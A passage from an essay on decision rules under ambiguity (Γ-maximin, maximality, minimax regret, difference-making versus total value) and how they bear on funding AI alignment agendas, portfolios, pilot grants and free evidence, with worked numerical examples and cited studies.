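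Where the ranking varies, it depends on which attitude is stronger. The risk-avoidant person who squares probabilities would value the ambiguous insurance at about 1.43 units with an optimism weight of 25 percent, but at only 0.95 under Γ-maximin. The steady programme ranks first only under Γ-maximin.

When the programmes are equally good on average, the steady one can be better than both of the others only for someone who is averse to ambiguity, a result Buchak calls surprising. Disliking risk should lead donors to insurance if they are trying to improve the world as a whole, though they often give it as their reason for preferring a charity with dependable results.

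Her result differs from the example with 10,000 units because she makes only the programme's effect ambiguous and leaves the background danger fixed. If the chance of catastrophe in that example were known to be 20 percent, the agenda would add between 2 and 200 units. Its worst case would then be 8,002 units in total value, against 8,003 for the safe option, or 2 against 3 in difference made. Γ-maximin would therefore favour the safe option on either measure.

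Ambiguity about the background risk makes the two funders disagree again only if the agenda is worth more in a more dangerous world. This is a natural assumption about alignment research, since a method for preventing an AI catastrophe makes no difference if none would have happened without it. But if the agenda lowered the chance of catastrophe by a fixed number of percentage points, its contribution would not depend on how great the danger was, and both funders would again agree.

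### Sufficient or necessary

An attempt to prevent a catastrophe may achieve nothing, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the attempt fails. In a simple model that separates these possibilities, a good future is worth 100 units, and a person can either work on preventing catastrophe or support a nearby project, such as a health programme, that adds 1 unit.

| What the person knows | Preventive work | Nearby project |
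|---|---|---|
| The work would be sufficient, but may be unnecessary | 100 for certain | 1 if catastrophe was coming, 101 if not |
| The work is necessary, but may be insufficient | 100 if it succeeds, 0 if not | 1 for certain |

Suppose the work is known to be sufficient and the chance that a catastrophe was coming is between 0.1 and 10 percent. The nearby project has an expected value of 91 to 100.9 units, so Γ-maximin favours the preventive work, which guarantees 100. Now suppose the work is known to be necessary and its chance of success is between 0.1 and 10 percent. The work is worth 0.1 to 10 units, so Γ-maximin favours the nearby project. A cautious person therefore makes opposite choices in the two cases, even though the range of odds and the break-even probability of 1 percent are the same.

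When the work is sufficient, the person should choose it unless their optimism weight is above about 91 percent. When it is only necessary, they should choose it only if that weight is above about 9 percent.

Mogensen's *Long-termism for risk averse altruists* asks whether altruists who are risk averse in Buchak's sense should be more or less willing to try to influence the long-run future. The model applies this question to ambiguity instead of risk, and its answer depends on where the uncertainty lies.

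It also depends on judging options by their total value rather than by the difference they make. Work that is known to be sufficient adds only 0.1 to 10 units compared with doing nothing, since it is probably unnecessary. Someone who applies Γ-maximin to the difference made would therefore choose the nearby project instead, even though the sufficient work guarantees a good future. When the work is necessary, doing nothing leads to certain catastrophe, which has zero value, so the total value equals the difference made.

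Few alignment agendas fit either case. No agenda is guaranteed to be sufficient, and any agenda may be unnecessary, because another team could solve the problem or the danger could turn out to be small. The example with 10,000 units includes both doubts. A funder who applies Γ-maximin to total value is pessimistic about the danger, which strengthens the case for funding the agenda, and about the research, which weakens it.

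### Why an altruist might look at the whole world

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that an altruist who is averse to ambiguity at all should be averse to it in the state of the world rather than in their own contribution. They illustrate the distinction with Ellsberg's two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mix of the two colours. Suppose a person will already receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and can add a $100 bet on black using either urn.

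On its own, the bet on the unknown urn has the more ambiguous payoff, but together with the existing bet it guarantees exactly $100. Adding the bet on the known urn instead gives an expected total between $50 and $150. Someone who dislikes ambiguity in what they end up with should therefore choose the bet on the unknown urn.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that the risk of human extinction is already highly ambiguous, with published estimates ranging from about 1 to 50 percent. They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, makes the state of the world more ambiguous. In the example with 10,000 units, however, the agenda slightly widens the gap between the lowest and highest totals, from 4,500 to 4,545 units, because nobody knows how well it works. This increase is acceptable under Γ-maximin because the lowest total also rises. An agenda with a known 5 percent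 chance of averting the catastrophe would narrow the gap to 4,275 units.

They also have a more basic reply to people who cite ambiguity as a reason against work on the far future, which is that ambiguity aversion is irrational. They do not argue for this claim, and they cite philosophers who reject it.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) develops the case against judging options by one's own contribution. It defines a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better. Someone who wants to make a difference has a slightly different aim, because the aim refers to themselves. Two benevolent people who agree on what is good want the same thing, but two people who want to make a difference may each want that difference to be their own.

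They set aside the desire to be the direct cause of good, as when Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child before a better rescuer can. They focus instead on the difference a person makes compared with doing nothing. By this measure, Jacinta has no reason to jump in, because the child does better if she stays out.

Even this measure can lead someone to wish for a worse situation. Jon, for example, can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will still die. If he always prefers to make a bigger difference, he will hope that the landslide is severe. The alignment funder could similarly hope for a dangerous world, since the agenda can contribute 500 units only if the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. Greaves and colleagues do not treat this objection as decisive, because Jon cannot choose the size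 of the landslide and should help in either case.

### How two cautious people can defeat their shared goal

Their stronger objection concerns people who act separately. Bussaba and Rochana each choose between Ellsberg's two urns, and someone then draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, while one on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5.

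Suppose both women think the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 percent. A bet on that urn then has an expected value of 4.2 to 6.3 lives, compared with 5 for the known urn. If each woman judges only the difference she makes and has an optimism weight below about 38 percent, both will choose the known urn. Exactly one will win, saving 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, but the result would have been worth 10.5 lives whatever the colour of the ball.

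Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat of goodness. Roughly, it happens when people share probabilities, yet every stable combination of their choices is certain to be worse than some other combination available to them. A combination is stable if nobody wants to change their own choice while the others keep theirs. This cannot happen to people who maximise expected value with shared values and probabilities. For them, the combination with the highest expected value is always stable, since they all agree that no change would improve it.

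The same thing could happen to two foundations. Suppose each can fund either a safe option worth 10 units or one of the two research programmes that rest on opposite hypotheses, whose expected values each range from 4 to 36 units. If both foundations apply Γ-maximin to their own contributions, both will choose the safe option, for a total of 20 units. If they funded different programmes, the total would be 40 expected units at every probability in the set.

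People who are averse to ambiguity in total value avoid strong collective defeat in the urn example, but they may still need to talk to each other. If Rochana chooses the unknown urn, Bussaba can remove all the ambiguity by choosing it too. But if Rochana chooses the known urn, Bussaba's bet on the unknown one would make the total ambiguous, with an expected value between 9.2 and 11.3 lives instead of exactly 10. With an optimism weight below 38 percent, Bussaba would choose the known urn as well. Both combinations are then stable, so the two women could end up with the worse one, though a phone call would prevent this.

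A different objection applies to risk but not to ambiguity. Suppose a coin toss determines how good the world will be:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

B is better for the world, because A leaves it with an even chance of 10 or 20 units and B with an even chance of 10 or 25. But A certainly adds 10 units, while B adds either 0 or 25. Someone who values the difference they make by its square root scores A at 3.16 and B at 2.5 on average, and so chooses A.

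Greaves and colleagues show that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes need not lead to this mistake. If one option offers better odds of a good world under every probability assignment in the credal set, it also makes a larger expected difference under every one. Its highest and lowest expected differences are therefore both larger, so α-maxmin favours it. Their main remaining objection to someone who is averse only to ambiguity is collective defeat.

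### Replies on behalf of caution about one's contribution

Greaves and colleagues note that people could avoid collective defeat by being cautious about the difference their group makes together. If Bussaba and Rochana can coordinate, they would then choose the unknown urn. But it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them. If it includes everyone whose choices matter, the group's contribution becomes hard to distinguish from the state of the world.

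Buchak leaves open a similar question, whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. If it is individual, each donor should treat what others give as part of the background, whereas if it is collective, donors should ask what their money achieves together, against a background of what would happen without any of it. The answer matters for alignment research, where a foundation's grant may look unnecessary only because the foundation expects others to pay for the work.

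Another possible defence of the preference for making a difference oneself is that doing so gives a person's life meaning. Someone who pays for bed nets can expect to have saved children, whereas a donor to research on extinction will probably have changed nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable but doubt that it is coherent for people who seek meaning through benevolence. If the preference works against benevolence, acting on it is an odd way to find that kind of meaning. They allow that other moral considerations may matter too. In *On the desire to make a difference*, a talk about the paper, Greaves says her message is to be careful with talk of making a difference, not to stop trying to make one.

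A foundation that has promised its donors dependable results has a better defence for choosing the safe option, because the promise is about what it achieves with their money. But the promise does not show that the safe option is better for the world.

Funders also usually know more about their own grants than about the future of civilisation. In the example with 10,000 units, a decision based on total value depends on the highest credible estimate of the danger. If the agenda has a 0.1 percent chance of working, Γ-maximin favours it over the safe option only when that estimate is above 30 percent, so the most alarmed forecaster could determine the grant. If the funder instead judges the difference the grant makes, the decision depends on the lowest estimate, because that gives the agenda its lowest score. The funder has to estimate the background risk in both cases.

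### Choosing the baseline

The difference a funder makes also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues assume that such a baseline exists, but only for the sake of argument. For a foundation that must spend its budget, doing nothing might mean leaving the money in the bank or renewing last year's grants.

*Better difference-making views*, an essay sympathetic to this kind of caution, objects that a fixed default favours the status quo. In the example with 10,000 units, Γ-maximin favours keeping whichever grant the foundation made first. If the foundation already funds the agenda and treats renewal as the default, moving the money to the safe option would make a difference of between −497 and 2.5 units, so the rule favours renewal. If it already funds the safe option and treats that as the default, switching to the agenda would make a difference of between −2.5 and 497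 units, so the rule favours staying with the safe option.

The essay also warns that fear of backfiring can lead to inaction. Suppose each grant had side effects with an expected value of anywhere from −30 to 30 units, independent of the other uncertainties. The lowest difference made would be −29.5 units for the agenda and −27 for the safe option, so Γ-maximin would favour doing nothing. People who judge the total instead of their own contribution would also do nothing, because the lowest totals would be 4,975 units for the agenda and 4,973 for the safe option, compared with 5,000 for doing nothing.

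The essay proposes several repairs, most of them designed for aversion to risk. One is to measure the difference in both directions, by scoring the action against the default, scoring the default against the action, and subtracting the second score from the first. With Γ-maximin, the result is

smallest difference + largest difference,

which is twice the midpoint of the range. In the example, measured against doing nothing, the agenda scores 500.5 and the safe option 6. The repair removes the bias towards the default, but it does so by giving the best and worst cases equal weight, so it also removes the aversion to ambiguity.

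Another repair is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. Suppose an action and the default each have a 50 percent chance of leading to a tornado, but in different circumstances. Someone averse to risk in the difference they make would reject the action, because it might cause a tornado that would not otherwise have happened. After sorting, the two options are identical and the objection disappears. But the method no longer measures what the action would change in any particular circumstances. It is also harder to use under ambiguity, because matching outcomes of equal probability requires knowing the probabilities. A funder could do the matching separately for each probability assignment in the credal set, but would still need a rule for combining the results.

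A funder could instead give up the fixed default. The essay suggests comparing each option with a random choice among all of them, with the best one available, or with every option in turn. For a cautious funder, comparing each option with the best one amounts to minimax regret, which favours the agenda in the example. Comparing each with a random choice between the agenda and the safe option also favours the agenda, which does at worst 1.25 units worse than the random choice, while the safe option could do 248.5 units worse.

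These replacements no longer favour whatever the foundation already funds, but most are menu-dependent, like minimax regret, so adding or removing an option can change how the others rank. The essay accepts such changes when there is an intuitive reason for them, and suggests removing clearly inferior options before comparing the rest. That would not remove the campaign to steer researchers away from the agenda, because it is the best option at some probabilities.

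## Portfolios of agendas and pilot grants

A funder who assesses proposals one at a time can turn down two agendas that are worth funding together. Suppose the two rest on opposite hypotheses about how advanced AI systems learn, exactly one of which is true. Each agenda produces 30 units of value if its hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, and funding it means giving up a safe option worth 10 units. The funder's credence in each hypothesis ranges from 10 to 90 percent.

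Each agenda alone has an expected value between 3 and 27 units. A funder using Γ-maximin would reject it, because its minimum of 3 is less than the 10 units from a safe option. Together, the two agendas have an expected value of 30 units whichever hypothesis is true, compared with 20 for two safe options, so the same funder would choose the pair.

| Use of the two grants | Expected value | Γ-maximin score |
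|---|---|---|
| Two safe options | 20 units | 20 |
| One agenda and one safe option | 13 to 37 units | 13 |
| Both agendas | 30 units | 30 |

Maximality also rules out choosing two safe options, because funding both agendas is better at every probability. It still allows funding just one agenda, which is the best choice if the probability of its hypothesis is above two thirds.

As with Elga's two bets, the danger is in deciding on each agenda separately. A foundation that applies Γ-maximin to one agenda in spring and the other in autumn, ignoring its existing grants each time, will reject both and is certain to end up 10 units worse off.

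The two agendas can differ in value. Γ-maximin would still fund the pair if one of them produced only 19 units when its hypothesis was true. But the pair would produce nothing if both hypotheses were false, so Γ-maximin would reject it if the highest credible chance of that was above one third.

### When splitting the money reduces ambiguity

Buchak works out when diversifying helps a donor who dislikes ambiguity. In her example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 adds 2 units of good if the charity that receives it is effective and 1 unit if it is not. Let p and q be the chances that the first and second charities are effective. The expected values are:

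everything to the first charity = 2 + 2p

half to each = 2 + p + q.

Suppose p and q each lie between 25 and 75 percent. If both could be 25 percent or both 75 percent, splitting the money is worth between 2.5 and 3.5 units. Giving everything to one charity has the same range, so splitting doesn't reduce the ambiguity. If p and q always add up to 100 percent, splitting is worth exactly 3 units. In that case, a donor with an optimism weight of 25 percent prefers to split, because they value an undivided gift at only 2.75 units.

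Diversifying therefore reduces ambiguity only if the probabilities of success are linked so that they cannot all be at their lowest at once. Buchak proves that without such a link, splitting the money is never better than the better of the two undivided gifts, whatever the donor's optimism weight.

A donor who dislikes risk has a reason to split whenever the two charities might not succeed or fail together, even if their successes are independent. A donor who dislikes ambiguity has a reason to split only if the probabilities of success are themselves linked. Buchak thinks such links are common in charitable giving. For example, rival research programmes on cancer or Alzheimer's disease may assume different causes, or the most hopeful estimates for two projects may come from opposing scientific models.

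Donors who simply maximise expected value can have other reasons to split their money. Extra money may do less good as a charity grows, or one project may make another more useful. Snowden, whom Buchak cites as a critic of her view, gives the example of one charity that diagnoses a disease and another that cures it.

Buchak's result also assumes that the rest of the world is not ambiguous in a way that favours one of the charities. A donor who knows that many people already support the first charity may reduce the overall ambiguity more by giving everything to the second. Suppose another foundation already funds one of the two 30-unit agendas. Adding the second agenda raises the lowest expected total from 3 to 30 units, while adding a safe option raises it only to 13. A funder who applies Γ-maximin to the state of the world should therefore choose the second agenda. A funder who applies Γ-maximin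 to the difference their grant makes should still reject that agenda, because its lowest expected contribution is 3 units, compared with 10 for the safe option.

### A hundred agendas with one unknown success rate

Most agendas are not natural opposites, so a funder may hope that simply backing many of them will help. Suppose the funder backs 100 independent agendas from the standard example, all with the same unknown success rate r. The expected number of successes is 100 × r, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰.

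| Shared success rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 | 63.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 | 99.997 percent |

Pooling agendas greatly reduces risk. If each has a 10 percent chance of success, a single agenda will usually fail, but 100 agendas will produce between 4 and 16 successes about 97 percent of the time.

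Funding a hundred speculative agendas instead of one does not reduce the ambiguity, because the highest expected number of successes is still a hundred times the lowest. If each success is worth 1,000 units, the portfolio's expected value is between 100 and 10,000 units, compared with 1,000 for a hundred safe options. These figures are all 100 times those for a single grant, so Γ-maximin rejects the portfolio just as it rejects one agenda.

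Giving each agenda its own unknown rate would not help either, because all the rates could still be 0.1 percent unless they constrained each other. Knowledge about the group as a whole would help. If the funder knew that exactly two of the 100 agendas would succeed, but not which two, the portfolio would be worth 2,000 units for certain. Γ-maximin would then fund it, even if each agenda's chance of success still ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent.

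This calculation assumes that every success adds another 1,000 units, which is doubtful if the agendas are different routes to the same result. If only the first success counts, the hundred agendas are worth between 95 and 999.97 units. That is less than 1,000 even at the highest success rate, so the funder should prefer the safe options.

A smaller portfolio could still be worth funding. When only the first success counts, the nth agenda adds

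1,000 × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ units,

because it matters only if the earlier ones have all failed. From the 38th agenda onwards, this is below 10 units at every rate in the range. A funder should therefore back at most 37 under any rule that respects unanimity across the credal set.

### A portfolio test for energy research

In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) applied a dominance test to public spending on energy research. They considered low, medium or high funding for each of five technologies: solar power, nuclear power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. This gives 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios, with budgets from $16 million to $417 million a year.

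Three teams, at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and FEEM, an Italian research institute, had separately asked experts how research funding would affect the cost and efficiency of these technologies. The teams' results differed, so Baker and colleagues kept a separate set of probabilities for each. They used an economic model to estimate the cost of limiting global warming to about 2°C for 1,000 combinations of future technologies. They then reweighted the estimates to match each team's probabilities under each portfolio, and added the cost of the research.

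A portfolio fails their test if some other portfolio has an expected cost at least as low under all three teams' probabilities and lower under at least one. This is nearly the same as maximality, except that a portfolio can fail even if it ties with the other under some of the probabilities. Checking the three teams' probabilities also covers every weighted average of them, because the expected cost under an average is the same average of the expected costs.

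Only 13 of the 243 portfolios survived. This table shows four of them, with expected costs in trillions of dollars.

| Basis for choosing | Funding for solar, nuclear, biofuels, biomass electricity, carbon capture | Harvard | FEEM | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass estimates only | Low, medium, medium, high, low | 22.7 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Equal weight on each team | Low, medium, medium, high, medium | 21.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
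| Minimax regret | Medium, medium, high, high, medium | 21.5 | 24.2 | 16.2 |
| Γ-maximin | High, medium, low, high, high | 21.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

The Γ-maximin portfolio is also the cheapest on the Harvard and FEEM estimates. On the FEEM estimates, it costs $1.7 trillion less than the portfolio chosen by weighting the teams equally. But if the UMass team is right, it costs about $4.9 trillion more than the best alternative.

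Five of the 13 survivors are not the cheapest under any weighting of the three teams, so E-admissibility would rule them out, just as it rules out the half-sized grant. Baker and colleagues keep them as options for negotiation because policymakers may have concerns that the model leaves out.

The test can also guide decisions about individual grants. All 13 surviving portfolios include high funding for electricity from biomass, and none includes low funding for nuclear power. Baker and colleagues use "the core" for the grants that appear in every surviving portfolio. These grants stay in the core if new evidence rules out some of the probabilities, so a government can make them immediately and study the disputed ones further. The teams disagreed most about solar power and biofuels. But adding a fourth team with different views could remove a grant from the core.

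Baker and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and note that another economic model would probably rank the portfolios differently. An alignment funder would face a harder problem because no established model converts progress on different agendas into a common measure of value.

The core can also be empty when some action is clearly called for. In the example with opposite hypotheses, three portfolios survive: both agendas together, or either one with a safe option. Neither agenda appears in all three, but every portfolio includes at least one, which a funder who looked only for core grants would miss.

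### Paying to find out

A funder can often learn an agenda's value only by supporting it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2024) includes this in a model of a research portfolio. The manager can invest in each project in either of two periods, and discovers a project's cost and return only by undertaking it. Projects that start in the second period produce only a fraction of their return. The manager aims to maximise the lowest expected return.

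Suppose an agenda's true chance of success is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and a pilot grant costing 1 unit would reveal which. The funder would then choose the agenda if the chance turned out to be 10 percent and the safe option if it turned out to be 0.1 percent.

| Option | Value if the chance is 0.1 percent | Value if it is 10 percent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 10 | 10 | 90 |
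| Agenda without a pilot | 1 | 100 | 9 |
| Pilot, then the better option | 9 | 99 | 1 |

A funder using minimax regret would choose the pilot, since it falls at most 1 unit short of the best choice. Maximality permits all three options. Γ-maximin rules out the pilot, because the safe option guarantees 10 units and the pilot only 9. At the pessimistic end of the range, the pilot leads the funder to the safe option, which a cautious funder would have chosen anyway, so the money spent on the pilot is wasted.

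This refusal is extreme. Let k be the funder's credence that the true chance is 10 percent. The pilot is worth 9 + 90k units, which beats the safe option if k is above 1.1 percent and beats funding the agenda immediately, worth 1 + 99k, if k is below 89 percent. A precise Bayesian would therefore fund the pilot in nearly every case, as would a funder with an optimism weight between 1.1 and 89 percent. A funder using Γ-maximin refuses only because the credal set includes values of k at or near zero. If the evidence justified a credence of at least 2 percent in the optimistic figure, the pilot's worst-case value would be 10.8 units and the same funder would choose it.

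The required credence is even lower if the result applies to several grants. Suppose the funder has ten agendas of the same kind, and one pilot would reveal the chance of success for all of them. The pilot still costs 1 unit but could now add 900, so it is worth funding if the credence k is above about 0.11 percent.

Real pilots are less reliable. If the true chance is 10 percent but the pilot wrongly indicates 0.1 percent, the funder chooses the safe option and loses 90 units. When this error occurs more than about 9 percent of the time, the largest regret from using the pilot is above 9 units, and minimax regret favours funding the agenda without a pilot. A single attempt at the full agenda would be a poor pilot, because it would fail nine times in ten even at the optimistic odds. A useful pilot has to test an earlier step that is likely to succeed if the agenda is promising and likely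 to fail if it isn't.

Minimax regret is menu-dependent, so other proposals on the list could also change how the pilot ranks. Adding the pilot does not change the other options' regrets, because it is not the best option at either end of the range.

### Evidence that widens the range

A funder who follows Γ-maximin rejects the pilot because of its cost, but may even pay to avoid free information. A precise Bayesian never has a reason to do this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of a precise Bayesian's decision, and raises it if the evidence might change the choice. Without the evidence, the Bayesian must choose one option for all possible results. With it, they can choose the best option for each result, which on average does at least as well as any single option.

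*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows why this does not carry over to credal sets. Two urns, X and Y, contain ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin will select an urn, and a person can bet on a marble drawn from it, winning 3 units if it is black and losing 1 if it is white.

The chance of black is exactly 50 percent, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. The bet is therefore worth 1 unit. If the person first learns which urn the coin selected, X or Y, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the bet is worth between −1 and 3 units.

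This is dilation, in which evidence widens the range of probabilities for a claim. After learning which urn it is, someone following Γ-maximin would refuse the bet and get nothing. If they foresee this, they will prefer to bet without knowing and will pay up to 1 unit to avoid finding out.

Suppose a funder is considering an agenda that produces 30 units of value if its method works and nothing otherwise. The method works on one type of AI system if a certain hypothesis is true, and on another type if it is false. The funder's credence in the hypothesis ranges from 10 to 90 percent, but the industry is equally likely to adopt either type whether or not the hypothesis is true. The agenda's chance of success is therefore exactly 50 percent, so its expected value is 15 units, which beats a safe option worth 10.

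Suppose someone now offers the funder a free report on which type the industry will adopt. Whatever the answer, the range for the chance of success would widen (dilate) to between 10 and 90 percent. The agenda's score would fall to 3 units, and a funder using Γ-maximin would choose the safe option. A funder who foresaw this would give up almost 5 units to avoid reading the report.

The funder could instead plan to read the report and fund the agenda anyway, which is also worth 15 units. But after reading it, a funder who still follows Γ-maximin will prefer the safe option and abandon the plan. Bradley and Steele argue that a sensible person predicts such changes of mind and allows for them. They compare this to Odysseus, who would rather sail past the Sirens untied but has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he would jump overboard. A foundation could commit itself by signing the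 grant agreement before reading the report. This would preserve the 15 units, but the report could then not change the decision.

### Is it irrational to avoid free evidence?

Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, since anyone who finds the evidence unhelpful can ignore it. They also think that a rational person may have a credal set. They do not blame dilation, the widening of the range after new evidence, which follows from the usual method of updating each probability in the set separately. They seem right not to blame it, because the wider range does not result from an error. The earlier figure of 50 percent was exact only because two kinds of ignorance cancelled out, and the report removes one of them.

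They attribute the problem to the decision rule and compare the credal set to a committee. Mrs. Black is certain that all the black marbles are in urn X, while Mr. White is certain they are all in urn Y. If Mrs. Black could make the later decision alone, learning would be worth 1.5 units to her instead of 1, because she would bet if the coin selected X and decline if it selected Y. Mr. White would do the opposite, with the same benefit. But the committee will make that decision together, so neither member can count on the choice that would make the information useful.

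Under maximality, the committee may accept or decline the bet after learning which urn it is. From Mrs. Black's point of view, learning could therefore be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5 units, depending on what the committee does later. Betting without the information is worth 1 unit, which is inside that range, so neither course is clearly better.

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires a person to pay to avoid free evidence, though it may permit such a payment. The rule always permits the later choices that each committee member would make alone, so by Good's theorem each member can see at least one permitted way for the committee to do as well by learning as by staying ignorant. Bradley and Steele prefer a rule of this kind to one that can require such a payment, and they cite earlier work showing that no rule for credal sets does better.

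This only partly solves the problem for someone who finds any such payment absurd, because maximality still permits it. A foundation could add a policy of always accepting free evidence, which maximality would never forbid.

In another reply, *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) accepts that Good's theorem fails for people with imprecise credences, but argues that they can value evidence in a different way, by deferring to the opinions they would have if they were better informed. This helps explain why the funder should respect the wider range it has after reading the report. The practical problem remains, because a funder who then applies Γ-maximin would still give up an agenda it had valued at 15 units for a safe option worth 10.

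### The Learning Trap

A funder who refuses every uncertain project never gets the results that might reduce the uncertainty. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an entry in an EA Forum competition, uses simulations of this problem to challenge DiGiovanni's argument that nobody is justified in ranking actions by their overall consequences. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote all of the essay's text and code, and dan.pandori reports having read the code and reproduced the results.

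In the main simulation, an agent makes 500 choices in a row. Each time, it can take a safe option worth nothing or try one of ten projects. The projects' true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half are harmful. Each trial gives a noisy indication of the project's value. Two of the agents have identical credal sets, in which a project's expected value before any trials ranges from −1.5 to 1.5.

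| Agent | How it chooses | Average total over 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Samples values from its beliefs and tries the best project if its sampled value is above zero | About 661 |
| Free-picker | Chooses at random among the options its credal set leaves open | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Tries a project only if its lowest expected value is above zero | 0 |
| Random | Chooses any project at random | Near 0 |

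The defaulter never tried a project in any of the 300 runs, because it would not try one until its ranges narrowed, and they narrowed only through trials. The free-picker started with 11 permitted options, but had fewer than two on average by the hundredth choice and one by the end. Its total did not differ meaningfully from the precise Bayesian's. dan.pandori concludes that the harm comes from treating inaction as the default, and that having a range does almost no harm.

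The result is less general than it sounds. The defaulter follows a version of Γ-maximin that considers only the next choice and places no value on what it could learn from a trial, whereas the precise Bayesian explores because it samples at random. dan.pandori calls the free-picker's rule maximality, but it is interval dominance. The two rules coincide only if the projects' expected values do not constrain each other.

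In a second simulation, the agent gets no feedback. It chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, and no evidence favours either. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess gained an average of 0.001 units, the same as tossing a coin and within the margin of error of zero. dan.pandori accepts that DiGiovanni is right about decisions like this.

The third model compares policies instead of single acts. A familiar field yields 1 unit per period. An unfamiliar field yields 2 units per period if it is favourable, but otherwise causes a single loss of 50 units, after which the agent returns to the familiar field. One visit reveals which kind of field it is. Over T periods, exploring therefore gains T units if the field is favourable, and costs 51 if it is not, including the period lost. Exploring is better if

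chance that the field is favourable > 51 ÷ (T + 51).

| Number of periods | Exploring is better if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84 percent |
| 50 | 51 percent |
| 100 | 34 percent |
| 250 | 17 percent |
| 500 | 9 percent |

Suppose the agent knows only that the chance is between 15 and 90 percent. Over 500 periods, exploring is better at every probability in that range, so maximality requires it. dan.pandori uses this example to argue that a person can sometimes rank policies over time even if they cannot rank the individual acts.

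The conclusion depends on the lower end of the range. With a lower end of 15 percent, exploring is better throughout the range only if there are more than 289 periods. With a lower end of 0.1 percent, as in the standard example, it takes about 51,000 periods. If the lower end were zero, no number of periods would be enough.

This result also depends on the harm happening only once. If an unfavourable field instead reduced the agent's income by 1 unit in every period, exploring would be better only if a favourable field was more than 50 percent likely, however long the agent had. An alignment agenda that permanently sped up the development of dangerous systems would be closer to this case.

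DiGiovanni raised three objections in the comments. First, he wrote that his argument implies there is no impartial reason to prefer any option, including inaction, which leaves room for reasons of other kinds. Second, becoming aware of some new considerations is different from becoming aware of all those that determine whether an action is good overall. Third, nobody knows how much time there will be to benefit from what exploration reveals. The model supports the third objection, since exploring is no longer better at every probability between 15 and 90 percent if the number of periods could be anywhere from 50 to 500.

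dan.pandori conceded that DiGiovanni does not strongly favour inaction, and described the remaining disagreement as mainly empirical. It concerns how much people can learn about the long-term effects of their actions, and whether getting better at short-term predictions helps with long-term ones.

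## How people and research funders treat unknown long odds

Most experiments on ambiguity offer odds of about one half, as Ellsberg's urns did, whereas a speculative agenda is a long shot. People seem to treat the two cases differently. In the experiments that Trautmann and van de Kuilen reviewed in *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), attitudes depended on how likely the outcome was and on whether it was a gain or a loss:

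| | Moderate chance | Small chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People avoid unknown odds | People seek unknown odds |
| Loss | People seek unknown odds | People avoid unknown odds |

A speculative agenda offers a small chance of a gain, so this pattern suggests its unknown odds would attract people. The review found mixed evidence on what causes these attitudes and how well they predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

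### A bag with ten colours

In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested the pattern with 501 people, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. The unknown odds came from a bag of 100 coloured chips in an undisclosed mix. Participants picked their winning colour before they knew what the experiment involved, so nobody could rig the bag against them.

In the test closest to a speculative agenda, the bag held chips of up to ten colours in unknown proportions, and drawing the chosen colour won €20. Participants first chose between this bag and one in which exactly 10 of the 100 chips won. They then compared the unknown bag with nine others whose known chances of winning ranged from 1 to 25 percent. The point at which a person switched to the known bags shows which known chance they considered as good as the unknown one.

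| Bet, with the chance if all colours are equally likely | Chose unknown odds | Median equivalent known chance | Answers consistent with neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent chance of winning €20 | 38.9 percent | 48 percent | 62.9 percent |
| 10 percent chance of winning €20 | 57.7 percent | 12 percent | 70.2 percent |
| 50 percent chance of losing €20 | 47.9 percent | 53 percent | 77.5 percent |
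| 10 percent chance of losing €20 | 63.0 percent | 9 percent | 66.7 percent |
| 10 percent chance of winning €10, otherwise losing €10 | 67.1 percent | 12 percent | 81.2 percent |

At even odds, participants leaned towards the known bag, as in Ellsberg's examples. With a 10 percent chance of winning €20, a small majority chose the unknown bag. That majority was not statistically significant, but the known chances that participants judged equivalent to the unknown bag were significantly above 10 percent. Among the 21 people whose answers were inconsistent with neutrality, 71.4 percent chose the unknown bag.

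The median of 12 percent overstates how attractive the unknown bag was. The list of known bags jumped from 10 percent to 13 percent, so Kocher and colleagues recorded anyone who switched between the two at 11.5 percent, even if they were indifferent at exactly 10. The median appears to be this figure rounded up, so the typical participant may have had no preference between the unknown bag and a known 10 percent bag.

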